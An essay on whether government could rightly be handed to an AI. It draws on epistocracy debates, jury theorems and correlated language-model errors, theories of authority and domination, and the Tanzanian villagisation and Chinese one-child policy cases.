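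Estlund's own defence of democracy again draws on the jury rather than on fairness, since tossing a coin between two candidates would be equally fair and nobody would accept that. A proper trial binds people even when the verdict is mistaken, partly because trials tend to get things right. Democratic laws can bind people for a similar reason, even if experts would decide better, provided that democracy does better than chance and better than any other system that all qualified views could accept.

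### What an examination selects

Estlund also worries that the people who pass a test of competence will share some bias that the test doesn't measure, and that the bias will do more harm than their knowledge does good. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens use a comparison with statins to show how general this problem is. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have more heart disease on average than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to those already at risk.

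The same may be true of political knowledge. Few people have a practical reason to learn what every candidate stands for, so those who learn it will often be partisans who enjoy winning arguments. Knowledge might improve each partisan's vote, but partisans as a group might still vote worse than people who know less, and a test of political knowledge would then select the partisans.

Brennan has replied that people mostly don't vote selfishly, so an educated electorate would not simply favour its own class. He argues more fully in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection and that the rest of the objection depends on questionable factual assumptions. Ingham and Wiens answer that the bias need not involve selfishness or prejudice. Members of a minority might favour the better party only because they tend to work in unionised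 jobs, and an examination that fewer of them passed would remove good votes by accident. Ingham and Wiens argue that nobody has given a reason to expect better decisions from epistocracy, though they don't conclude that democracy makes better ones.

Brennan's favourite proposal, government by "simulated oracle", is meant to deal with this. Everyone votes on policies as well as candidates, takes a short test of political knowledge and gives demographic details such as age, race and income. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would want if it were well informed, and the government does that. In a made-up town, half the people are rural and half urban, but only 10 of the 50 who pass the test are rural. Eight of those 10 want a subsidy for country roads, as do 12 of the 40 urban people who pass. If only those who passed could vote, the subsidy would lose with 40%. Under the simulated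 oracle, the two groups get equal weight because each is half the town, so support is the average of 80% and 30%, and the subsidy wins with 55%.

The calculation corrects for where people live, because the survey recorded that, but it can't correct for whatever led ten rural people to study politics when their neighbours didn't, which is the difference that worries Ingham and Wiens. In *Tu Quoque*, a reply to critics, Brennan says the oracle may not count as epistocracy, since everyone can vote, including children. But the oracle does let a statistical model override what people asked for, and in that respect it resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that acts on what wiser versions of us would want.

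### Could a crowd do as well?

Inferring a right to rule from competence also requires assuming that knowledgeable individuals decide better than large groups. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that this assumption can be false. Suppose that a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter independently has the same probability of being right. If that probability is above one half, the majority's probability of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

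If 1,001 voters are each right 52% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, which is better than an expert who is right 85% of the time. On average, about 521 voters are right, and a majority needs 501. The standard deviation is √(1,001 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 15.8 votes. The majority is therefore wrong only when the number of correct votes is about 20 or more below average, or about 1.27 standard deviations, which happens roughly one time in ten. If each voter is right only 48% of the time, the majority is right about 10% of the time.

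Estlund doubts that democracies can rely on this result. Political choices often involve more than two options, and somebody has to narrow them to two. He adds that voters may do worse than a coin flip because of their prejudices. People in a racist society, for example, could get every question about race wrong.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't secure it. Voters who never talk to each other still read the same news, speak the same language and share the same assumptions, so evidence that misleads one of them tends to mislead the rest, and the group can't correct for it.

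*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for how much correlation reduces the effective number of voters. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two voters' correctness, from 0 for independent voters to 1 for identical ones. Then *N* voters are worth only about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 1,001 voters and a correlation of 0.01, that is 1,001 / 11, or 91. The table shows how correlation affects the majority when each voter is right 52% of the time.

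| Correlation between voters | Majority right, 1,001 voters | Majority right, 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 65% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% |

A correlation of 0.01 between voters, too small to notice in conversation, removes most of the gain from having many voters. Adding 999,000 voters then hardly helps, because any number of voters with that correlation is worth at most 100 independent ones.

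Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who has proposed a world citizens' assembly on AI, defends the judgment of crowds in her book *Democratic Reason*. She relies more on diversity than on Condorcet. The social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page had shown that, under certain conditions, a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best ones, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. For example, six transport economists might agree to close a bus route with few passengers, while a hospital cleaner would know that the night staff all travel on the first bus. Nobody can tell in advance whose knowledge a decision will need, so Landemore wants everyone, or a random sample of everyone, to join the discussion.

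The political theorist Russell Muirhead has criticised Landemore, arguing that political questions often have no correct answer for a crowd to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that jury theorems need only some standard that doesn't depend on the vote itself, and that often the problem is that the question is unclear. Voters in a presidential election, for example, may be looking for the person who would best serve the public good or the one who would best satisfy their wishes. Muirhead's criticism seems right about many disputes over what a country should want, but mostly wrong about factual questions such as whether a bridge will stand. It doesn't help epistocrats, though, because experts can't know the correct answer to a question that has none.

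Making a group more diverse can worsen its decisions if the new members are much less competent than the existing ones. Landemore has shown that clever people are not automatically the best rulers. This undermines the simple argument for epistocracy, but it doesn't prove that parliaments or assemblies will outperform a superintelligence.

### A million copies of one model

An AI government could assemble a huge crowd of its own, because a company that can pay for the computers can run a million copies of a model and have them vote. Voting helps correct random slips, such as one copy misreading a figure, but not mistakes that every copy makes because they all come from the same training. If the copies all reason alike from the same evidence, they belong in the bottom row of the table, and the vote of a million copies is right 52% of the time.

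Even models from different companies are far from independent. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek judged the same stocks on the same dates. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while three independent voters of equal skill would have been right 64.9% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models acting as judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

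These were narrow tasks, and market forecasts may be unusually prone to shared enthusiasm. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency across hundreds of models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, which is at least roughly double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, which weakens the case that progress will make a council of AIs safer.

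A test of legal knowledge gives some support to epistocrats. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. Following the best model would therefore have worked better than holding a vote. However, the researchers knew which model was best because they had an answer key, and nobody has one for political decisions such as next year's budget.

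Choosing AIs for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks than groups of similar ability. The gain was often small. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 8.0 to 7.8 per 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, they fell by 4.3 per 100, but the groups also failed to agree on 5.5 more questions per 100. For a government, that might be an advantage, since a split among the advisers could show people where to look more carefully, but only while there are people who can look and who have the power to decide.

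### An AI as philosopher king

Brennan thinks Plato was right about philosopher kings, but he agrees with Aristotle that there aren't any. Real people are not wise enough for the job, and an office with that much power attracts people who would abuse it. Many supporters of a handover believe, in effect, that AI companies are about to build a philosopher king.

Arguments from good results make it hard to refuse such a candidate. Brennan says in the draft of *Against Democracy* that the choice between democracy and epistocracy depends on which would perform better. If that is the only test, there is no reason to consider only humans. Slater (2025) similarly says in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that if the case for replacing parliaments with separate single-issue legislatures succeeded, it could be extended to support decisions by advanced AI. But Brennan's own epistocracy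 would stop well short of a handover. In the Los Angeles Times article, he treats basic rights as non-negotiable, spreads power widely and keeps courts, constitutional limits and checks and balances.

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI. If the AI's competence is beyond dispute, that seems right about several of them. An examination might select voters with a hidden bias, but if everyone could see that an AI's decisions were better, any bias it had would not matter. The case of Sally and her sister is no longer a problem, because nobody has to sort competent citizens from incompetent ones. Brennan observed in 2011 that no reasonable person could object to an examination if indisputable evidence showed it to be accurate, and the same would be true of an AI with such evidence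 of its competence. Estlund conjectured that no undemocratic system could win the agreement of all qualified views, but a long public record of success by an AI might prove him wrong.

But "beyond dispute" is a very demanding condition, and it is much easier to meet for means than for ends. Suppose a city's AI predicts that closing two libraries would pay for a clinic that would keep 30 people a year out of hospital. Nearly all of its thousand earlier predictions of this kind came true. The councillors could all accept the figures and still disagree about whether the clinic is worth the loss of the libraries. Another thousand accurate predictions wouldn't settle that disagreement. Ingham and Wiens note that epistocrats avoid producing evidence that informed people vote better because they would first have to say which option was best, and reasonable people disagree about that. Anyone trying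 to certify an AI's judgement about ends would have the same problem.

Perhaps there are moral truths and an AI could discover them. It would then be like the believers in Estlund's example, who have the true faith but can't convince their reasonable neighbours of it. Being right would not give those believers authority over the doubters, and it isn't obvious why it would give an AI authority over humans.

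Giving the AI authority over means while people keep authority over ends is the right way to begin, but the two can't be fully separated. If a government tells an AI to halve road deaths, the AI could lower speed limits, ban motorcycles or track every driver. Each option sacrifices something people value that the instruction didn't mention. People can keep authority over ends only if they can see the means, reject them and change the instruction, which makes the arrangement a delegation.

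The expert/boss objection therefore survives, since it never depended on doubts about the expert. Estlund's doctor still needs the patient's agreement, even after curing a thousand other people. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the binding use of AI judgements about what the public wants as "a new form of epistocracy". People normally authorise a government on conditions, but the paper asks who would be qualified to resist "a judgment deemed superintelligent". Bertsou and colleagues reach a related conclusion in a chapter that *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises. Human experts and AI both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question, and can make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. Philip Pettit would add that subjects who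 cannot resist their ruler are dominated, however well the ruler treats them.

Brennan's comparison with the voting age also fails if the ruler is an AI that knows better than any human. A citizen who failed Brennan's examination could study and try again, but no amount of study would qualify anyone for a share of power under such an AI. The exclusion would be permanent and would cover everybody, which has one advantage over human epistocracy, since no class of citizens would rule another.

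Donahue's own objection is that every form of epistocracy, including rule by AI, denies a people adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement together. If an AI had abolished slavery by decree in 1700, millions would have escaped terrible suffering, but no society would have changed its own mind. The objection has limits, since hardly anyone would leave people enslaved for another century so that their society could abolish slavery itself. Donahue identifies a real loss, but it may matter a great deal when people are already safe and fairly free, and much less when the alternative is a catastrophe.

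A further difficulty is who would certify the AI. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified only if people who adopt a policy of obeying do not run into problems very similar to those the authority was supposed to correct. Voters who can't judge economic policy would have to judge whether an AI deserved to make it, and whether it still did after its makers had updated it. Brennan's principle requires that such a high-stakes decision be made competently by competent people. If voters are as ignorant as he says, they aren't fit to approve a handover, and the case for replacing them is weaker if they are fit. His partial answer is that people may recognise a good judge of politics without being one, much as patients choose surgeons. But patients can ask how earlier operations went and change surgeons if the first operation goes badly.

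## Would rule by a kind and competent AI still wrong people?

Suppose that twenty years after the city gave its budget to an AI, the pension fund is sound, the buses run all night, and nobody has found any sign that the AI favours its makers or anyone else. Residents then have no reason to complain about the AI's alignment or competence, but they might still object to the arrangement itself.

### Government as a service

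In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander argues that people ruled by a kind and competent AI would have no grievance, because the state is a service provider and people may automate services. On this view, residents want clean water and safe streets from their council much as they want letters from the post office, and nobody has a grievance if a machine sorts the letters faster and loses fewer of them.

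The comparison works better for street lighting than for law. A customer can usually cancel a service, but a state decides which services to provide and can imprison people who refuse to pay for them. Citizens of a democracy are more like members of a housing co-operative, who get their repairs done and also appoint the manager. A handover to AI could provide perfect repairs but leave the members as tenants, with no say in who manages the building. Alexander could reply that the members only wanted a vote in order to get good repairs.

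In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, which he called the service conception of authority, is that an authority is legitimate over a person on some matter if she will act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself. A diabetic, for example, already has reason to keep her blood sugar steady. If the program in her insulin pump does this better than she can, she should follow it. The directives must also rest on her reasons, so a program that set her dose to please the manufacturer would have no authority over her.

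For Raz, following a directive means letting it replace one's own judgement. This makes sense, even if it sounds servile. Suppose the program picks the right dose 95% of the time and the diabetic does so 80% of the time. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she always takes the dose she would have chosen anyway and is right only 80% of the time. A council that vetoed a better-informed AI at every disagreement would waste the AI's knowledge in the same way. But the council could reserve its veto for signs that the whole system had gone wrong, such as a year of failed forecasts.

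Raz also limited his test to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. An AI might predict happy marriages far better than couples can, but few people would think this gave it authority to pair them off. A whole people may have decisions of this kind too. Voters in a colony might choose independence knowing that it will make them poorer, and most of us think the choice is theirs even if they choose badly. If decisions about a country's constitution or about war are similar, competence alone can't give an AI authority to make them.

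Raz's test also applies separately to each person and each matter. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he observed that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, since she knows more about them than it does. A superintelligence might know more than every pharmacologist, but people would still need to find that out, and philosophers disagree about whether Raz's account requires them to. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* objects that his test fails to identify when a democratic authority is legitimate. A voter may know that she would have picked a better mayor than the majority did, and still owe the winner some obedience because she had the same say as everyone else. An AI could pass Raz's test without giving her an equal say.

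### The kindly master

A Roman slave with a gentle master might do as he liked for years, but the Romans still counted him unfree because he needed his master's permission. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has built a theory of freedom on this idea. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says a person suffers domination when another agent has the power to interfere at will in her choices. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In Pettit's modern example, staff can speak freely at election time only because their employer, who could sack them for their political opinions, allows it.

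A kind AI with the final say would be in the employer's position. Even residents who criticised it and went unpunished would depend on its goodwill. If only the AI's good character restrains it, it is still a master, though an excellent one, so its alignment is not a check on its power. If people can direct and correct the AI, they do have a check, but then they haven't handed over control.

On this view, not every power over people is a serious wrong. Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. People have enough security in these when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Lifesavers on a beach dominate nobody by rescuing swimmers, but they would if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. An AI that controlled the police, the courts and people's incomes would have that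 kind of power, while one with the final say over road repairs would be like an ordinary lifesaver.

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks Pettit has identified the wrong complaint. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people object to slavery and caste because these place them below another person. He considers it a category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body such as a state. It seems to follow that an AI nobody controlled could not make people inferior either, unless it counted as a person. In *Replies*, Kolodny also welcomes changing society's material and symbolic frameworks so that they give nobody more power, authority or unmerited regard than others. An AI that governed everyone alike might do this better than a parliament.

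Kolodny also argues that Pettit's theory counts too much as domination. Any crowd of strangers could band together and interfere with someone, so if the mere possibility of interference were domination, nobody could ever escape it. Pettit replies that a group that might form is different from an agent that already exists. The strangers have no common will and may not know what they could do together, so there is a risk that they will dominate someone, but they do not yet do so. By the same distinction, when the city hands its budget to an AI, the AI gains the unchecked power over residents that was previously only a risk.

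Much then depends on who controls the AI. If thirty engineers can quietly retrain it, residents are subordinate to those engineers, and both philosophers have grounds to object. If nobody can, only Pettit's objection remains. If the AI were also certain to stay benevolent, that objection would be only that people depend on it, and people could reasonably disagree about how bad dependence is if it never leads to harm. But no real population would be certain of the AI's benevolence, so for them dependence would also be dangerous.

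### A passive people

Pettit's complaint would stand even if rule by AI had no effect on people's character, but Mill thought that rule by a good despot would make people worse. In another chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, he discusses the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were good. Even if the despot were also all-seeing, he writes, the result would be "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He argues that people who can't influence public questions have little reason to study them, and in time care only about their own households. He concludes that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energies more.

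Mill considered a despot who allowed a free press and let people manage their local affairs. The public would then form opinions, and sooner or later most people would oppose him on something. If he gave way, he would in effect be a constitutional monarch. If he refused, he would have to suppress his opponents or live with permanent hostility. An AI might avoid this dilemma by governing so well that no opposition arose, but the lack of opposition might also mean people had stopped paying attention.

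Mill's evidence for this effect on character is fairly thin. He pointed out that the free towns of Italy and Flanders were livelier than the feudal monarchies around them, but those towns also lived by trade, which may explain the difference just as well. Citizens of modern democracies also do little governing, so someone who votes twice a decade and never sits on a jury would lose less under AI rule than an ancient Athenian would have. Mill would probably have taken this as a reason to give people more governing to do, since he valued jury service and parish offices for teaching people to think beyond their private interests.

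### Decisions nobody can follow

Citizens who do pay attention may be unable to follow what their government is doing. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, which threatens the government's legitimacy even if its results improve.

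Danaher's example is Amazon's "chaotic storage" system, which puts each item wherever the warehouse has room and records its place by barcode. This is faster and wastes less than shelving similar items together, but workers can't find anything unless a program plots their route. They know what the system is for, but nobody could keep track of how it works. Danaher fears that useful programs, added one at a time, will make public decisions just as hard to follow. If a program selects people for tax audits, he thinks they must be able to examine and dispute the factors it uses, though they needn't understand every detail.

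Danaher doesn't want to switch the programs off. They can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and they may treat minorities more fairly than officials do, although they can also reproduce officials' biases. One compromise is human review, and a 1995 European directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated processing. Danaher doubts that review would be enough. Reviewers can't check a program they don't understand, and if they do understand it, everyone else has to trust them, which brings back rule by experts.

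He also considers giving each citizen a personal AI to explain the government's AI, but he suspects that people would just defer to their assistants. His evidence comes from chess teams that paired a person with a computer, where top-ranked players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine too often. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues, against Danaher, that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms might not be bound by those constraints in the way human rulers are. This seems right about traffic lights, since hardly anyone minds not knowing how a city times them. It is less convincing when an AI rejects a family's application for a council flat. A system that is right 99% of the time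 still makes 200 mistakes in 20,000 applications, and those 200 families need reasons they can challenge. An AI that discussed its decisions with each applicant could meet much of Danaher's demand, if someone could check whether the reasons it gave were the real ones.

### Comfort without self-direction

Teslo and Zhou object to a life in which people have everything except a part in directing it. Under a handover, Teslo writes, people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer steer, which she considers closer to a dystopia than a utopia. She has also found no satisfying account of how people would stay useful to one another once machines had replaced their labour. A nurse, for example, matters to her patients partly because they need her, and automation would take that away even if people kept all their political powers.

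Zhou is more concerned with what people make of themselves, and writes that "the only future worth building is one that allows us to perfect ourselves." A friend of his asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun (an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible) of Pokémon Blue. The friend had never speedrun the game, but after a couple of days of prompting he had a new world record. Zhou's reaction was "I don't want this". By contrast, he takes some pride that a recent Claude model can often recognise his unpublished essays, because he worked for years to develop his own voice.

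One reply is that people can still choose to do difficult things. They run marathons although cars are faster, and a benevolent AI would be unlikely to stop Zhou from writing his own essays. This reply is weaker for a society than for an individual, because a town isn't really governing itself if nothing depends on what it decides.

Zhou also denies that there is a single human will for an AI to serve, because he sees every person and every group as a coalition of wills struggling for control. Any permanent settlement would therefore have permanent losers, and he thinks they would be right to reject it. The losers of a democratic election can regroup and win a later one. A kind AI might compensate its losers generously, but it would also decide how much compensation was enough.

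### What people will pay to decide

It is hard to measure whether people value deciding for themselves, because someone who keeps a decision may just expect to make a better choice. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives with a two-part experiment. In the first part, a player called the principal could choose a project and pay for effort that raised its chance of success, or leave both to another player, the agent. The principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for the principal to give up control. At that minimum, the principal should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up.

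Each of these options amounted to a lottery, with known chances of known payments. In the second part, the researchers offered principals the same lotteries with no decision attached and asked how much certain money each was worth to them. Principals who cared only about money would have valued the two lotteries equally. Most valued the lottery from giving up control more highly, by about 17% on average. A typical principal with a lottery worth 100 points would let the agent decide only in return for a lottery worth about 117. Caution about risk can't easily explain the gap, because the same people valued both lotteries.

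*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports that people in France and Japan also valued control for its own sake. Of the three motives it tested (self-reliance, a desire for power, and a desire for independence from others), only self-reliance had a significant effect. If this holds outside the laboratory, people want something closer to what Mill and Zhou defend than to Pettit's freedom from a master.

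These results are hard to apply to politics. A principal who keeps control makes the decision alone, but a voter in a large city keeps only a tiny share of each decision. Groups also behave differently from individuals. In later experiments, teams that reached decisions smoothly put much less value on keeping control of them, often close to none, while teams that quarrelled valued it very highly. An electorate is probably more like the teams that quarrelled.

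The principals also gave up control for only one round at a time, so the 17% reflects the value they placed on a single decision and is little guide to how much people would want in return for giving up control permanently. Even taken at face value, it suggests that many people would accept a handover if the benefits were large enough. And wanting to decide something doesn't give a person the right to decide it. Many managers, for example, hold on to decisions they should leave to their staff.

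### What a power of recall would fix

Pettit's objection would lose most of its force if residents kept a power to dismiss the AI that worked in practice and that they shared fairly equally. If only the mayor could trigger a recall, the mayor would become their master. A shared power of dismissal would also give people a remedy if the AI governed less well than they had believed, and it would let those who came of age after the transfer undo it.

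Recall would do much less for the family that wants a council flat. They need reasons for the decision in their own case and a way to appeal it, and they can't get either by persuading half the city to dismiss its government. Recall also wouldn't protect Zhou's permanent losers if they were always in the minority, because they would need rights that the majority could not remove.

A power of recall would hardly help with passivity, uselessness or the loss of self-reliance, because people could hold it for fifty years and still leave everything to the AI. These are objections to relying heavily on AI, whoever has the final say, so anyone who finds them convincing should worry about delegation too. Such problems also affect whether the power of recall would last, because people who had stopped following public affairs might not notice when they needed to use it.

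## What happened when sincere planners overrode local judgement?

No country has handed its government to an AI, so nobody can observe how that turns out. But governments have often taken decisions away from the people who knew a place or a child best, in order to benefit those same people. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, moved millions of farmers into villages where they could have schools and clean water. China's leaders limited most couples to one child because they thought the country could not otherwise escape poverty. In 2020 England's exam regulator replaced teachers' grades with calculated ones, so that pupils would not gain or lose by having generous or strict teachers. English pupils got their teachers' grades back after four days, while Chinese couples waited 35 years for the right to a second child.

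### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

The best-known explanation for such failures predates all three cases. In the 1940s many economists thought a central board could run an economy if it had enough facts and mathematics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek replied that the board could never get the facts. He mainly meant local knowledge, the practical knowledge of particular places and people that is hard to write down or send to a centre. A shipping agent, for example, may earn a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty.

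Much of this knowledge is lost on its way to the centre because officials compile it into statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that matter. A ministry may record 500 tractors without knowing that 40 of them need a spare part, and by the time it finds out, the part may have arrived. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should decide, with prices giving them the information they need about conditions elsewhere. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why.

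This argument applies even if the planners are well-meaning and intelligent. Hayek thought that even a perfect way of choosing the experts would solve only a small part of the problem. Estlund was willing to grant that experts know better, but Hayek doubted that anyone at the centre could know better.

His solution works less well for things that have no price. Nobody buys and sells exam grades or permission to have a second child, so in such cases people need another way to pass on what they know, such as voting, complaining or refusing to co-operate.

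### Tanzania's villages

According to the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), about 11 million of the country's 12 million rural people lived scattered across the land at independence in 1961. Nyerere told parliament in 1962 that the state couldn't bring schools, hospitals, clean water or tractors to isolated homesteads. From 1967 he promoted "ujamaa" villages, named after a Swahili word for familyhood, where neighbours would farm some of their land together. He also hoped the villages would prevent a class of rich farmers from turning everyone else into hired labourers.

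There is good evidence that Nyerere was sincere. He said that nobody could establish socialist communities by compulsion, and *Peasants and Bureaucrats* (Coulson, 1975) quotes his view that "people can only develop themselves". Such statements are easy for a politician to make, but Nyerere also accepted slow progress for years. A history from the United Nations University reports that less than 20% of the population moved during six years of voluntary resettlement. He later admitted in public that officials had moved people to places without water or enough farmland. In 1985 he gave up the presidency voluntarily, which few rulers of his generation did.

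But even in the 1967 statement that rejected compulsion, he wrote that it might sometimes be necessary to make farmers grow a certain crop until they saw that it gave them a more secure living. This is paternalism, overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. In December 1973 he extended it to where people lived and ordered everyone into villages. Juma Mwapachu, an official who carried out the order in one district, justified this by saying that most Tanzanians were leading a "life of death" and that the state had to act as their father.

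The farmers knew a lot that the planners didn't. Many of them grew coffee, bananas and beans together in one field. Agricultural officers thought this backward, although research was already showing that some such mixtures were productive and good for the soil. Families who lived beside their crops could guard them from pests. Others depended on land that flooded every year, and the planners moved some of them to poor soil on higher ground. The planners also put many villages along main roads, where officials could easily reach them. About 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming, so people had to walk long distances to fields they could use.

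People who objected had little protection. In the Dodoma region in 1970, villagers threw out an agricultural officer who refused to discuss a plan to absorb their private plots. The authorities then barred an MP who had supported the villagers from standing again and put the ruling party's district chairman under house arrest. During the national campaign, officials threatened to withhold famine relief from people who resisted moving, and in many places they burned or pulled down houses to stop the owners from returning.

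Young party members in the remote south-west began founding communal villages in 1960, years before Nyerere made them a policy, and he had held one up as a model. When officials ordered each family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that it was hard work for no profit. In 1968 the party banned their association and seized its property. Good intentions alone can hardly explain this, since officials who only wanted co-operative villages would have left these in place. Coulson's research, which Scott follows, suggests that officials carried out the parts of the programme that increased their own power and evaded the parts that would have reduced it.

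Nyerere reported that about 2 million people lived in villages in 1973, 9.1 million in June 1975 and 13 million soon afterwards. The increase of 11 million probably overstates the number who moved, though it is sometimes taken as that number. Officials' careers depended on impressive totals, and in some regions they relabelled existing settlements as planned villages. African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) cites Scott's estimate that the state forcibly relocated at least five million people, and other estimates that 80 to 90% of the rural population were in the villages.

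The effect of the forced moves on farming is harder to isolate. Tanzania imported huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975, and Nyerere said the money would have bought a cow for every family. But he ordered the moves only at the end of 1973, when drought and higher oil prices were already hurting the economy (The Citizen, *Nyerere's 'ujamaa' villages as economic development clusters*). The moves therefore can't have caused the first year's imports. They probably made the following years worse, because they disrupted planting and left many farmers on unfamiliar or unsuitable land.

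The government abandoned the programme in the 1980s, roughly a decade after the order. Many people then tried to return to their old land but found others using it, which led to disputes over who owned it.

### Song Jian and the one-child policy

The motives behind China's policy were more mixed. Deng Xiaoping took over a very poor country in the late 1970s. According to Marketplace's (2010) summary of a book on the policy by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, he wanted to improve people's lives in order to secure his own legitimacy. The best sign that the leaders were sincere is that they applied the policy to their own supporters. They announced the policy in September 1980 in an open letter to members of the Communist Party and its youth league, and officials enforced it more strictly in the cities, where most of the educated elite lived, than in the countryside.

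The scientific case for China's one-child policy came from Song Jian, a missile expert trained in the Soviet Union. Missile engineers use control theory. They write equations for how a system changes, choose a target, and calculate which control settings will reach it. Song applied this method to population, with the birth rate as the control. If every couple has one child, each generation is about half the size of the one before. His group claimed that China, which then had nearly a billion people, should aim for 700 million or fewer by about 2080, and could get there only if women had close to one child each.

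At a conference in Chengdu in 1979, Song and a colleague presented six computer projections of China's population. Guo, Yi and Zhang (2026), in *From Birth Control to Pronatalism*, say that the projections "decisively crushed" the more cautious arguments of social scientists, partly because defence scientists had enormous prestige. Even flawless calculations would not have justified the policy. The target of 700 million rested on contested ideas about the limits to growth, and a government cannot simply set a birth rate, because couples react to its attempts to do so.

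*Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh, 2005) calls Song the scientific architect of the strict one-child policy and argues that he persuaded China's leaders it was their only option. *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (Greenhalgh, 2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, disputing the common American view that it was just the product of a repressive regime. Song may not have been decisive, though. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) points out that the leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978 and that it isn't clear how they reached their decision. At the least, Song's projections made a drastic measure look scientifically necessary, which made it harder for anyone without a computer to argue against it.

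Rural couples wanted more than one child because they needed help on the farm, and many wanted a son. Their resistance helped bring a concession in 1984, when the government began to let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. This came after the harshest year of enforcement, 1983, when China recorded 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. From 1991 the government denied promotion to local officials who missed their birth targets, so officials who listened to villagers risked their careers.

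Whyte and colleagues show that most of the fall in China's fertility came before the one-child policy, which its defenders credit with preventing 400 million births. Chinese women had close to six children each in 1970, about 2.75 at the end of that decade, and about 1.45 by the time Whyte and colleagues wrote, so about 70% of the fall came before the policy began. After it began, fertility went up and down for most of the 1980s.

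The figure of 400 million prevented births also has a weak basis. The original estimate was 338 million for the years 1970 to 1998. It was calculated by extending a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 and 1970 and counting the entire shortfall below that line as prevented births. On that line, China would have had 28.4 births per 1,000 people in 1998. Sixteen countries with birth rates similar to China's in 1970, none of which forced people to limit births, averaged 22.0 by then.

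These findings do not show that coercion was ineffective. The 1970s campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children was already coercive. Local birth planners tracked women's menstrual cycles and harassed those with unauthorised pregnancies until they agreed to an abortion. Whyte and colleagues think this coercion was the main reason fertility fell in that decade, but Guo and colleagues review two estimates that attribute only about 30% and 50% of the fall to the campaign. Stanford SCCEI's *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades* attributes 38% of China's fertility decline to the one-child policy, a larger role than Whyte and colleagues give it. That estimate compares Han Chinese families with minority families, who were largely exempt. If minorities copied their neighbours' smaller families, as they seem to have done in the 1970s, the comparison would understate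 the policy's effect.

Even if the one-child policy greatly reduced births, that wouldn't show it was necessary. Whyte and colleagues cite research showing that China could have come close to replacement fertility, about two children per woman, under a two-child rule with longer gaps between births. Its East Asian neighbours reached fertility below that level through economic growth and voluntary programmes. The one-child policy also led some parents to abort or abandon girls, so the next generation had far more young men than women.

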